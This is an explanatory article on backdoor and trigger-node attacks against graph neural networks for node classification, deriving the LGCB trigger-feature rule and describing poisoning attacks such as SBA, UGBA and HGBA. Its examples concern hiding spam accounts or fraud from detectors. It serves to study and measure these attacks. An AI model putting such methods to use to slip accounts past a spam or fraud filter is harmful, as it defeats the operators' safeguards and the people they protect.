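# Backdoors in node classification: injected trigger nodes and feature triggers

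## Node classification, message passing and what a backdoor is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. One of its most common uses is node classification, in which the model assigns each node to one of a fixed number of classes, using the node's own features and those of the nodes around it. Using the neighbours makes the model more accurate, but it also lets anyone who can link to a node influence how the model classifies it. A backdoor exploits this kind of vulnerability. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model behaves normally except when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. The trigger may be one or more new nodes linked to the node under attack, or a small change to that node's own features. An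 attacker wants a trigger that works nearly every time and that no statistical check of the data would detect. Researchers' main dispute about these attacks is whether one trigger can do both.

Suppose the operator of a social network wants to find spam accounts. Each account is a node, each friendship is an edge, and each account has a list of numbers, called features, that describe its profile and posts. Moderators have labelled a small share of the accounts "ordinary" or "spam", and a model has to label the rest. The network is an attributed graph G = (V, E, X), where V is the set of N accounts, E is the set of friendships, and X is a matrix whose row i holds the features of account i. The adjacency matrix A records the friendships, with A_ij = 1 if accounts i and j are friends and 0 if not.

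### The graph convolutional layer

Most GNNs work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them with its own and transforms the result. The standard version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). One layer computes

H' = σ(S H W).

Here H has one row per node, and in the first layer it is simply X. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts. Every node shares the same W. The function σ acts on each entry separately and is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph enters only through S:

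S = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

Adding the identity matrix I gives every node a link to itself (a self-loop), so that its own features survive the mixing. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree, its number of links, with the self-loop included. If d_i is the number of neighbours of node i, then for two linked nodes, or for a node and itself,

S_ij = 1 / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)),

and S_ij = 0 for every other pair.

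Suppose account v has three friends: a, who has no other friends, b, who has eight friends in all, and c, who has 24. In the layer's sum, v's own features get weight 1/4, a's get 1/√(4·2), or about 0.35, b's get 1/√(4·9), or about 0.17, and c's get 1/√(4·25), or 0.10. A friend with few links therefore counts for more than a popular one, and here a counts for more than v itself. The four weights add up to about 0.87, not 1, so the layer takes a weighted sum and not, strictly, an average.

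One layer thus combines each account with its friends. A second layer brings in friends of friends, because it mixes vectors that the first has already mixed; in general, L layers reach nodes up to L steps away. Kipf and Welling's two-layer classifier is

Z = softmax(S ReLU(S X W₀) W₁),

where softmax turns each node's row of scores into probabilities over the classes. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to make the correct labels probable, and it scores the model on labelled nodes only. Unlabelled nodes still appear in S and X, however, and so still take part in the mixing. An injected node therefore needs no label of its own to affect what the model learns.

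Backdoor researchers usually also test GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT). *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, in which each node samples a fixed number of neighbours, aggregates their vectors, and concatenates the result with its own vector instead of blending the two. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAT, which replaces the fixed weights in S with weights it computes from the features of the two linked nodes.

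The usual reason mixing helps is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar labels or features. For labels, the simplest measure is edge homophily, the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class.

Using information from neighbours can make a model much more accurate. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which presents a collection of standard datasets, reports results for several models trained to sort computer science papers into subject areas. A plain neural network that used only each paper's own features classified 55.5% of the test papers correctly, while a GCN that also used the citations between papers classified 71.7% correctly. An operator who ignored all neighbours to shut out hostile ones would lose accuracy on that scale.

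### Nodes the model has and has not seen

Researchers test node classifiers in two ways. In transductive testing, the test nodes are in the graph during training, and only their labels are missing. Kipf and Welling did this on the citation graph Cora, training with 20 labels per class and the feature vectors of all 2,708 papers. In inductive testing, the test nodes are absent during training, like users who sign up after the operator has built its spam filter. Kipf and Welling designed the GCN for transductive use, but the survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that it can also be used inductively. The sizes of W₀ and W₁ do not depend on the number of nodes, so the operator can compute a new S for a new graph and keep the old weights.

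Inductive testing makes the attacker's job harder because the trigger, or the rule for producing triggers, has to work on unseen nodes. In a transductive test, the attacker can tune a trigger to the nodes it will later be used on. Most work on backdoors in node classification uses the inductive setting, following *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

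### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack perturbs the model's input without changing the model. Once the filter is running, the spammer adds or drops friends until the filter fails to flag the account. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the operator trains a worse model. Nettack, a well-known example, changes the graph before training to lower the model's accuracy on chosen nodes.

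A backdoor attack also poisons the training data, but the attacker wants the model to stay accurate on everything except inputs that carry the trigger. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, divide the attack into three steps: generating the poisoned data, training the model on them, and activating the backdoor. In the social network it might go like this. The attacker picks a few dozen accounts, links each of them to fake accounts with specially designed profiles, and arranges for the chosen accounts to carry the label "ordinary". The operator trains on this graph, and the model comes to associate such fake friends with ordinary accounts. Later the attacker links fake accounts of the same kind to a spam account, and the filter lets it through. If f is the trained model, v a node with true class y_v, and v* the same node with a trigger attached, the attacker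 wants

f(v) = y_v and f(v*) = y_t,

where y_t is the target class, here "ordinary". The spam account is the target node, the accounts that the attacker tampered with before training are poisoned nodes, and the fake accounts are trigger nodes.

Evasion attacks need no access to the training data, but Dai and colleagues give computation as one reason to use a backdoor instead. Many attacks that rewire a graph have to search for the best edges to add or delete for each new target, and the time and memory this takes grow with the square of the number of nodes. A backdoor attacker does most of the computation once and can then attack new targets with little more. Dai and colleagues also compared UGBA, their own backdoor attack, with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that inject nodes. Against RobustGCN, a network built to resist perturbed graphs, both evasion attacks succeeded on 74% of the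 targets in a large citation graph, and UGBA succeeded on 95%. The comparison was uneven because UGBA had also poisoned 160 training nodes, so the gap is better read as a measure of how much access to the training data helps an attacker.

### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the usual threat model for node classification, the attacker sees the training graph, including its features, edges and labels, but does not know the architecture or weights of the operator's model. The attacker therefore designs triggers against a surrogate model and hopes they will also work on the operator's model. Before training, the attacker may attach triggers to a small number of nodes, limited by a poison budget, and set those nodes' labels. Once the model is in use, the attacker may attach a trigger to any target node.

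Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, call this a gray-box attack. They assume that the defender has the poisoned graph but does not know which nodes are poisoned, which class is the target, or what kind of trigger was used. The meaning of "gray-box" varies between papers. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), the gray-box attacker sees only a small part of the training data. Yang and colleagues use the term for any partial access, which may include knowledge of the architecture.

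Parts of this attack are realistic. Dai and colleagues point out that social networks collect many of their labels from user reports, which an attacker can file, and that linking fake accounts to users is fairly easy. They add that rewriting the links or attributes of existing accounts is impractical, because the attacker does not control them. By this argument, injected trigger nodes are more realistic than triggers that change a node's own features. The argument is much weaker when the attacker owns the target node, as with the spam account. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, describe a similar case in which a fraudster uses triggers to hide illegal behaviour from a bank's fraud detector. The assumption hardest to meet is probably that the attacker sees the whole training graph, since few platforms would publish their friendship data together with their moderators'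 decisions.

### Scoring an attack

Two numbers summarise an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test nodes that the backdoored model classifies correctly, which researchers compare with the accuracy of a model trained on a clean graph. Neither number means much alone. A model that assigned every node to the target class would have an ASR of 100%, but its operator would soon reject it. On Cora, UGBA reached an ASR of 97% with a clean accuracy of 83.9%, against 83.1% for models trained on the clean graph, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

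A low attack success rate (ASR) can overstate an attack's effect, because it includes nodes that the model would have put in the target class anyway, unless the experimenters exclude them. In Dai and colleagues' results for Pubmed, a graph with three classes, older attacks had ASRs of 22% to 28% after a defence deleted edges between dissimilar nodes. When the same attacks faced the same defence on a graph with 40 classes, their ASRs fell below 0.1%. Much of the 22% on Pubmed is probably the target class's usual share of predictions.

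The standard test also comes from Dai and colleagues. They remove a random 20% of the nodes, attach triggers to half of these to measure the ASR, and measure clean accuracy on the other half. The remaining 80% form the training graph, in which a tenth of the nodes have labels and another tenth are used for validation. A trigger has at most three nodes, and the target class is always 0. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN, and the reported figures are averages over 15 runs, five each on GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. Zhang and Dai follow the same protocol, and Pan and Chen still use the 80:20 split with the test nodes divided in half.

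The benchmark graphs, too, are nearly always the same four.

| Graph | Nodes | Features per node | Classes | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 500 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 500 | 7 | 0.32 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 128 | 40 | 0.66 |

(The backdoor papers give Cora 1,443 features, apparently a misprint that one paper took over from another.)

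Cora and Pubmed are citation networks whose features record the words in each document. OGB-arxiv, the *Open Graph Benchmark* dataset on which the GCN did so much better than the plain network, is also a citation network, but its features are averages of word embeddings, which are numerical vectors that represent words. In Flickr, as *GraphSAINT* (2019) describes it, the nodes are images, and an edge joins two images that share a property such as a location, gallery or commenter. None of the four datasets contains user accounts or bank transactions, the examples that the attack papers use to explain why backdoors matter.

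The homophily figures for Cora, Pubmed and Flickr come from *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), and the one for OGB-arxiv comes from *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021). Mironov and Prokhorenkova warn against comparing edge homophily across graphs with different numbers of classes, because when there are few classes, many edges join nodes of the same class by chance. Their corrected measure is 0 when edges and labels are unrelated and 1 when every edge joins nodes of the same class. It is 0.92 for Cora, 0.77 for Pubmed and 0.23 for Flickr. Flickr is the outlier on both measures, and even clean models do badly on it, with an accuracy of about 46%.

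Poison budgets vary between papers, so their ASRs are not directly comparable. On Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv respectively, Dai and colleagues poison 10, 40, 80 and 160 nodes, Zhang and Dai poison 10, 40, 160 and 565, and Pan and Chen poison 40, 160, 160 and 565. Only labelled nodes contribute to the training loss, so poisoned nodes that make up a tiny part of the graph can be a much larger share of the training labels. In Cora, ten poisoned nodes are under 0.4% of the graph but add ten false labels to fewer than 300 true ones, or roughly one for every 25.

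The random split probably overstates attack success slightly, as it does model accuracy in general. The official split of OGB-arxiv is by date, with models trained on papers published up to 2017 and tested on papers from 2019 onwards. A GCN scored 71.7% on that split and 73.5% on a random one. Similarly, a trigger tuned on today's accounts would have to work on accounts created later, which the standard test does not measure.

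## How one attached node can change a prediction

In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) attack a trained GCN without poisoning its training data or changing its weights. They design a single new node, and once the attacker links it to a target node, the GCN nearly always puts the target in the class the attacker chose. They call this a neighbouring backdoor. Training plays no part in the attack, so the whole effect comes from message passing.

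Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the model's weights but not change them, whereas the usual gray-box attacker cannot read them either. In one version, the attacker never sees the training data. They have in mind operators who download a ready-made model or pay another company to train one. In the social network, the attacker would have a copy of the spam filter and be able to open one fake account. The attacker designs the fake profile once, to make the filter predict "ordinary", and then uses it to befriend whichever spam account they want to hide.

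### The enlarged graph

Call the trigger node u and the target node v. Let x_u be the row of u's features, and let e be a row of N entries that records u's links, with a 1 for v and 0 for every other node. The enlarged adjacency and feature matrices are

A′ = [ A eᵀ ; e 0 ] and X′ = [ X ; x_u ],

where the semicolon starts a new row. (Chen and colleagues put a 1 in the bottom right corner of A′. That would give u two self-loops, since the GCN adds one to every node anyway, and it is probably a slip.)

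Each feature here is 1 if a particular word appears in a profile and 0 otherwise. All of u's features start at 0, and the attacker may set q of them to 1, where q is the feature budget. The problem is to choose which q features to set.

### Deriving the best features

On the enlarged graph, the two-layer GCN computes these scores before the softmax:

H = S′ ReLU(S′ X′ W₀) W₁.

S′ is the normalised matrix S built from A′. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so v gets the target class t if the t-th entry in its row of H is the largest. The ReLU makes the search awkward. Whether a hidden unit passes anything on depends on everything mixed into it, so the value of one trigger feature depends on which others the attacker has set. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the ReLU, and the two weight matrices collapse into one:

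H̃ = S′² X′ W₀ W₁ = S′² X′ W̃.

W̃ has a row for each feature and a column for each of the k classes. Each entry measures how strongly the row's feature counts towards the column's class. The column for class c is w̃_c.

The score of v for class c is now a weighted sum over all nodes. Only one term in that sum involves the trigger, so it can be separated from the rest:

h̃_c = s · x_u w̃_c + r_c.

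Here s = (S′²)_vu is the weight with which u's features reach v, and r_c is what all the other nodes contribute, v included. The margin of the target class over a rival class c is then

h̃_t − h̃_c = s · x_u (w̃_t − w̃_c) + (r_t − r_c).

The attacker needs this to be positive for every rival, and has only one x_u with which to do it. Chen and colleagues add the margins together. The sum can run over all k classes, because the margin of t over itself is zero:

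Σ_c (h̃_t − h̃_c) = s · x_u (k·w̃_t − Σ_c w̃_c) + a constant.

Let g = k·w̃_t − Σ_c w̃_c, which has one entry for each feature. Since s is positive and the constant does not involve x_u, the attacker only has to maximize x_u g. Setting feature j to 1 adds g_j to x_u g regardless of the other features, so the best choice is to set the q features with the largest entries in g to 1.

The same features are best whichever node v the attacker attacks, because g does not depend on v. The degree, neighbours and features of v enter only through s and r_c, which do not affect the ranking. Dividing g by k gives a more intuitive version of the rule, which ranks each feature by its weight for the target class minus its average weight over all classes. Chen and colleagues call this method the Linear Graph Convolution Backdoor (LGCB). It needs only the two weight matrices.

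### A worked example

Suppose v has two neighbours, a and b, neither of which has any other links, and the attacker now links u to v. Counting self-loops, v has degree 4 and u has degree 2, so S′_vv = 0.25, S′_uu = 0.5 and S′_vu = 1/√8, or about 0.354. In two layers u's features can reach v in two ways: they can stay at u for one layer and then move, or move first and then stay at v. Adding the two gives

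s = 0.354 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.354 ≈ 0.265.

(With the extra self-loop in Chen and colleagues' matrix, s would still round to 0.265.)

There are three classes, class 3 is the target, and the nodes have four features with the weights below.

| Feature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entry in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| f3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| f4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

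For f2, for example, g is 3 × 3 − (0 + 1 + 3) = 5. With q = 2, the attacker sets f2 and f4, whose weights add up to (1, 1, 5). After scaling by 0.265, they add about (0.27, 0.27, 1.33) to v's scores. Suppose all the other nodes contribute (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), so that v would be in class 1 with a featureless trigger attached. Setting the two features brings its scores to about (1.17, 0.57, 1.53), which flips the label to class 3. Setting f2 alone would also have flipped the label, but only narrowly, with class 3 at 1.00 against 0.90 for class 1.

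The trigger also affects v's neighbours. Node a is two steps from u, so u's features reach it with a weight of 0.354 × 0.354, or 0.125. That is less than half the weight at v, but it could still change the prediction for a neighbour that was already close to the decision boundary.

### Where the derivation can fail

The attacker needs class 3 to beat its strongest rival, but g measures the sum of the margins over all rivals, so a feature with a high entry in g can still leave a rival ahead. Take a fifth feature, f5, with weights (−4, 3, 2). Its entry in g is 3 × 2 − (−4 + 3 + 2) = 5, the same as for f2, so with q = 1 the rule could select either. But f5 raises class 2's score more than class 3's, and its entry is high only because it lowers class 1's score so much. If f5 were the only feature set on the trigger in the example, v's scores would be about (−0.16, 1.10, 0.73), and the model would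 assign v to class 2.

The formal problem that Chen and colleagues set out has a related gap. They maximise the margin over each rival class separately and count v as successfully attacked if every maximum favours the target class. But each maximum may require a different trigger, and the attacker can attach only one. The right objective would be to maximise the smallest margin. The r_c then no longer drop out, and the best features differ from node to node, so a trigger that works on all of them becomes a compromise. With only two classes there is a single rival, so the two objectives coincide and LGCB is exactly optimal for the network without its ReLU.

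The other approximation is dropping the ReLU. In the real network, the ReLU removes some of the trigger's effect wherever a hidden unit is negative, and which units are negative depends partly on v's features and neighbours. A comparison with methods that use the full network can show how large the resulting error is, which can't be determined from the derivation alone.

### Three methods that use gradients

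Chen and colleagues built three such methods by adapting existing attacks. Each first links a featureless trigger to the training nodes, then uses the gradient of an attack loss, computed through the whole GCN, to estimate which features would do most to push those nodes into the target class.

GB-FGSM greedily sets one feature at a time. It computes the gradient, sets the most promising feature to 1, and repeats with that feature in place until it has used up the budget. GB-PGD lets features take any value between 0 and 1 and improves them together over 100 steps, scaling them back whenever their total exceeds the budget. It then treats the values as probabilities, draws 20 random binary triggers, and keeps the best one that fits the budget. GB-IG averages the gradient at 10 to 100 points along a straight line between a trigger with no features set and one with every feature set, then selects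 the top q features at once.

All of these methods take more computation than LGCB, which does not use the graph. On BlogCatalog, a social network of bloggers, GB-FGSM took roughly ten thousand times as long as LGCB at the largest budget Chen and colleagues tried.

### How well the trigger works

The target model is a two-layer GCN trained on a tenth of the nodes, and the results are averages over five runs. The Flickr graph here is a social network of 7,575 users, not the image graph that later backdoor papers use, and the Cora graph has 2,485 nodes, slightly fewer than the usual version. The ranges below run from the hardest target class to the easiest.

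| Graph (features, classes) | Feature budget q | ASR of GB-FGSM | ASR of LGCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog (8,189, 6) | 200 | 83–95% | 82–95% |
| | 400 | 94–99% | 93–99% |
| Flickr (12,047, 9) | 50 | 90–97% | 89–97% |
| | 200 | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Cora (1,433, 7) | 50 | 68–97% | 65–97% |
| | 200 | 96–100% | 94–100% |
| PubMed (500, 3) | 1 | 71–89% | 73–89% |
| | 10 | 98–100% | 98–100% |

LGCB is at most three points behind GB-FGSM at either end of these ranges, so ignoring the ReLU and summing the margins weakens the attack very little on these models. Clean accuracy does not change, because without the link the model and its input are the same as before.

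On PubMed, one feature is enough to move most nodes to the target class, and ten features move at least 98% of them, whatever the target class and method. Cora's class 6 is the hardest case. At q = 50, GB-FGSM and GB-PGD reach 68% there, LGCB 65% and GB-IG 61%. More features usually help, but GB-IG's success rate on that class falls from 80% at q = 100 to 78% at q = 200, perhaps because no useful features are left and the method must still use the whole budget. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to how closely features and labels are related in each dataset. Nodes with many neighbours also need a larger budget, which is consistent with the formula for s.

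These results depend on having the model's weights. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the training data but not the model and designs the trigger on a surrogate with a different initialisation, data split and number of layers. LGCB's success rates fell from 83–99% to 71–99% on Cora (q = 100) and from 95–99% to 61–89% on BlogCatalog (q = 400). BlogCatalog has 8,189 features and only about 520 training nodes, so many entries of W̃ are probably specific to one training run, and a trigger tuned to them does not transfer well to another.

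### Giving the trigger node more links

By default, u is linked only to v. Chen and colleagues also tried linking it to v's neighbours. Across six target classes per graph, the success rate rose from 62–94% to 90–100% on BlogCatalog, from 46–60% to 66–87% on Cora, and from 73–87% to 84–98% on Flickr.

In the worked example, if u links to a and b as well as to v, its features can also reach v through them, and s rises modestly from 0.265 to 0.292. The extra links help the attack mostly by making v's own features count less in its prediction. Their weight falls from 0.44 to 0.29 because other nodes' features take up a larger share. The links also make the attack easier to notice and require the attacker to befriend several accounts instead of one.

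Chen and colleagues conclude from this test that the trigger can work without a direct link to the target, but they report no results for a trigger linked only to the neighbours. The arithmetic in the example supports their conclusion, since if u were linked only to the neighbours, it would still reach v with a weight of 0.222, not far below the original 0.265.

An earlier attack of a similar kind also provides experimental evidence. In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) attach two fake nodes to each of a few existing target-class nodes that the attacker controls. They tune the fake nodes' features using the gradients of 20 sample nodes from other classes, then link the controlled nodes to a victim, so that the fake nodes are two steps away from it. With three controlled nodes and six fake ones, the attack succeeded on 83% of victims on average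 over the citation graphs Cora, PubMed and Citeseer. The averages for single target classes ranged from 55% to almost 100%. Part of the effect must come from the controlled nodes themselves, since they belong to the target class.

### Is it a backdoor?

Dai, Zhu and Luo also leave the model unchanged, and they use one set of fake features for every victim. They class their attack as evasion. Chen and colleagues do much the same thing with one node and call it a backdoor, which is also a reasonable name.

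Under most definitions, "evasion" is the better term. The glossary in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a backdoor attack as a kind of poisoning. The vocabulary lists universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on most inputs to an ordinary model, under evasion. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) makes the same distinction, because universal perturbations work on uncontaminated models, while a backdoor may compromise some of the training data. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), all backdoors modify the model and no adversarial examples do. Work on graphs mostly follows this usage. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Tao, Cao and colleagues also fool a GNN by injecting one node,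 and they call this evasion. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same term for an attack in which the attacker also chooses the label, as Chen and colleagues' attacker does.

The weak results without the model's weights support the same conclusion. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a backdoor differs from evasion in that one trigger should work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. The neighbouring backdoor works well across inputs, but it doesn't poison the training data, and its success on BlogCatalog drops considerably when the model changes.

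The case for calling this a "backdoor" rests on what the attacker can do, regardless of how the weakness arose. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are just as exploitable when a programmer left them by accident. It defines a backdoor by four conditions: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger sends most inputs to the target class, the same trigger works on all of them, and a person would still classify the altered input as before. Chen and colleagues' trigger meets the first three and arguably the fourth, since a person would still classify a spam account as spam after it gained one friend.

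Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for such "natural backdoors" in 56 image and language models that nobody had poisoned, and found 315. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of images to the target class, while the planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. This weakens a practical distinction drawn in *Hidden Backdoors*, that planting a backdoor allows smaller triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues also argue that universal perturbations are a narrower idea than natural backdoors, because they have no particular target class and must be imperceptible. Having a target class cannot separate the two ideas for graphs, however, because Dai, Zhu and Luo's attack has one.

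Recent papers still use "backdoor" in the broader sense. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) search for image changes that turn a commercial nudity filter into a classifier of people by demographic group. They acknowledge that they implant nothing, and describe the attack as activating a backdoor that was already there. *No Matter What You Do* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors from GNNs, lists the neighbouring backdoor alongside attacks that do poison the training data.

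The narrower definition, under which this attack is universal evasion, is more useful to an operator, because "backdoor" suggests that there is something in the model to clean out. Inspecting the training data cannot reveal a neighbouring backdoor, since the data contain nothing suspicious, and retraining on trusted data would not remove it. The surrogate tests give a rough idea of what would survive retraining. Against a model trained under different settings, triggers still worked on most nodes of BlogCatalog and Cora for almost every target class. An operator can instead examine new links and new nodes while the model is in use, or train a model that depends less on any one neighbour.

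*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that an attacker can design triggers to resemble the usual neighbours of the target class, and that such triggers can flip a node's predicted label even in a cleanly trained model, "thereby constituting an evasion attack". A high attack success rate (ASR) after poisoning may therefore include many nodes that the same trigger would have flipped without poisoning. To isolate the backdoor's effect, an experimenter would have to test the same triggers on a model trained on the clean graph and subtract that ASR from the poisoned model's.

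## How poisoned training ties a trigger node to a class

In a neighbouring backdoor, the attacker searches for trigger features that work with a trained model's fixed weights. An attacker who can poison the training data can instead choose the trigger first and let the operator's training fit the weights to it. This attacker does not need to see the weights or exploit a weakness that the model would have had anyway.

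### A loss with two terms

Let V_L be the set of honestly labelled nodes and V_P the set of poisoned nodes. Write G_v for the part of the graph that can affect the prediction for node v, g_v for the trigger that the attacker attaches to v, and a(G_v, g_v) for the same part of the graph with the trigger in place. When the operator trains a model f with weights θ on the poisoned graph, the loss, as Dai and colleagues write it, is

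L(θ) = Σ_{v in V_L} ℓ(f_θ(G_v), y_v) + Σ_{v in V_P} ℓ(f_θ(a(G_v, g_v)), y_t).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the stated label. The operator sees a single sum over labelled nodes, and only the attacker knows which nodes belong to the second term. To make that term small, the model has to assign the poisoned nodes to the target class y_t. Most of these nodes belong to other classes and have the features of those classes, and the trigger is the only thing they all share.

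The network without its ReLU shows how the trigger comes to carry the label. In that network, the scores for v depend on a single vector, s · x_u + b_v, where s · x_u is the trigger node's weighted features, as before, and b_v collects the features of every other node in range, v included. Suppose that training adjusts the collapsed weights W̃ directly. One step of gradient descent on a poisoned node then changes the weights for class c by

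Δw̃_c = η (1[c = t] − p_c)(s · x_u + b_v),

where η is the step size, p_c is the probability that the model currently gives to class c, and 1[c = t] is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. Each poisoned node therefore pushes the target class's weights towards both the trigger's features and its own background b_v. The backgrounds differ from node to node, and many honestly labelled nodes with similar backgrounds push the other way. If no clean node has a neighbour like u, nothing pushes back on the trigger's share.

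Suppose a trigger has a single feature, f, that no clean node has, and f's weights start at zero for all three classes. The attacker targets class 3 and poisons five nodes from class 1 and five from class 2. The model at first gives each poisoned node a probability of 0.8 for its true class and 0.1 for each of the others. With s = 0.265, as in the earlier example, and a step size of 1, the first step raises f's weight for class 3 by 10 × 0.265 × 0.9, or 2.39, and lowers its weights for classes 1 and 2 by 1.19 each. Linking the trigger to a node now raises class 3's margin over either other class by 0.265 × 3.58, or about 0.95. The poisoned nodes started with a margin of ln 8, or 2.08, in favour of their true class. If the other weights don't change, the trigger overcomes that margin on the third step. Untriggered nodes do not have f, so its new weights don't affect them or reduce clean accuracy.

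By the same arithmetic, a trigger should be easy to learn if it is rare among clean nodes, it pushes in the same direction each time it appears, and the poisoned nodes have little else in common. Attack designers have pursued these properties in quite different ways.

### A fixed random subgraph

The simplest design attaches the same small subgraph to every poisoned node. It comes from *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), whose attack later papers call SBA. The attack targeted graph classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole graph. It picked t existing nodes at random and replaced the connections among them with a fixed pattern, without adding any nodes.

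Zhang, Jia and colleagues reasoned that the trigger pattern should not occur in clean graphs, so that the model would associate it with the target class. They generated a random subgraph with the Erdős–Rényi model, which links each pair of nodes independently with probability ρ, because a complete subgraph, with every pair linked, would be distinctive but easy for a defender to search for. The Erdős–Rényi model worked better than two other random models that imitate real networks, which they attribute to those models producing subgraphs that look too much like ordinary ones. On a dataset of Twitter users, a trigger about 30% as large as the average graph caused 90% of graphs from other classes to be classified as the target class, and accuracy on clean graphs fell by 0.03.

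For node classification, Dai and colleagues adapted SBA by linking a new random subgraph to each poisoned node and giving its nodes features. SBA-Samp copies the features from random real nodes. SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real ones. Neither variant tunes the trigger to any model, so the link between trigger and class comes entirely from training. SBA-Gen is nearly always more effective, probably because a randomly drawn vector is a less ordinary combination of features than one copied from a real node, so fewer clean nodes weaken its link to the class during training.

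### A trigger for each node

GTA (Graph Trojan Attack), which Xi, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed subgraph with a generator, a small neural network that takes in a node and produces a trigger for it. UGBA also uses a generator, which takes the features of the node under attack and outputs the features of up to three trigger nodes and the links among them. A link must be either present or absent, so the generator rounds the link values to 0 or 1 when it builds the trigger, but uses the unrounded values to compute gradients.

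Unlike a fixed subgraph, generated triggers differ from node to node. The model can still learn them as long as they move its internal vectors in a consistent direction, and the attacker can train the generator to achieve that.

This training is circular. The best trigger depends on the model, and the model depends on the triggers in its training data. The attacker doesn't have the operator's model either, so a surrogate stands in for it. The usual formulation is a bi-level problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. The inner problem fits the surrogate's weights to the two-term loss above for a given generator. The outer problem chooses the generator whose triggers, attached to any node in the graph, make that surrogate predict the target class. Solving the inner problem completely for every small change to the generator would take far too long, so UGBA alternates between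 the two:

1. Choose the poisoned nodes, relabel them, and start the surrogate and the generator with random weights.
2. Hold the generator fixed, attach its current triggers to the poisoned nodes, and train the surrogate for five steps.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the generator by one step, so that its triggers send more nodes to the target class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.
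5. Attach the final triggers to the poisoned nodes, release the graph and keep the generator for later targets.

As a shortcut, the gradient in step 3 leaves out how a change in the triggers would also change the surrogate trained on them. Unlike GTA, UGBA also penalises trigger nodes in this step if they do not resemble their neighbours.

The scheme takes little compute. For OGB-arxiv, training took 42 seconds on one graphics processor, and attacking a new target took 0.0017 seconds on average. Step 3 rewards any trigger that fools the surrogate, so part of the attack success rate (ASR) may again not result from the poisoning.

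### A link to one existing node

*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes HGBA, an attack that adds no nodes to the training graph. Its trigger is a connection to one particular existing node. The attack is built for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node and edge. In a graph of papers and authors, for instance, two papers are connected if they share an author. Chen, Li and colleagues call such a route between two nodes of the same type a metapath. The attacker chooses the metapath that is most useful for classification, connects the poisoned nodes to the trigger node along it, and changes the poisoned nodes' labels.

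HGBA chooses as its trigger the node with the lowest betweenness centrality, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. Such a node is usually at the edge of the network and has few links. A node with many links would already be connected to clean nodes of many classes, whose labels would conflict with the association the attacker wants the model to learn.

The evidence for choosing a trigger node by its low betweenness is weaker than the argument for choosing a quiet node. Of the nodes Chen, Li and colleagues tried, the one with the lowest betweenness gave the highest ASR on all three of their graphs, though only narrowly on the film graph IMDB. On two of the three graphs, that node also had the lowest degree, so the test cannot separate the two measures there. To their surprise, some of the best-connected nodes did nearly as well on the citation graph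 ACM and the bibliographic graph DBLP. The trigger node also stops being quiet once the attacker connects it to all the poisoned nodes, because it then has many new neighbours, which a defender could look for.

The attacker can activate the backdoor in two ways. They can hide an account of their own by connecting it to the trigger node, for example by using the same smart contract in a cryptocurrency network. They can also attack an account they don't control by creating a replica, a new node with the trigger node's features, and connecting it to the victim. The replica works because a GNN classifies nodes by their features and links, not their identities, and it has learned to assign the target class to nodes that have a neighbour with these features. HGBA's trigger is therefore close to a fixed feature pattern carried by a single node, although Chen, Li and colleagues present it as based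 on relations.

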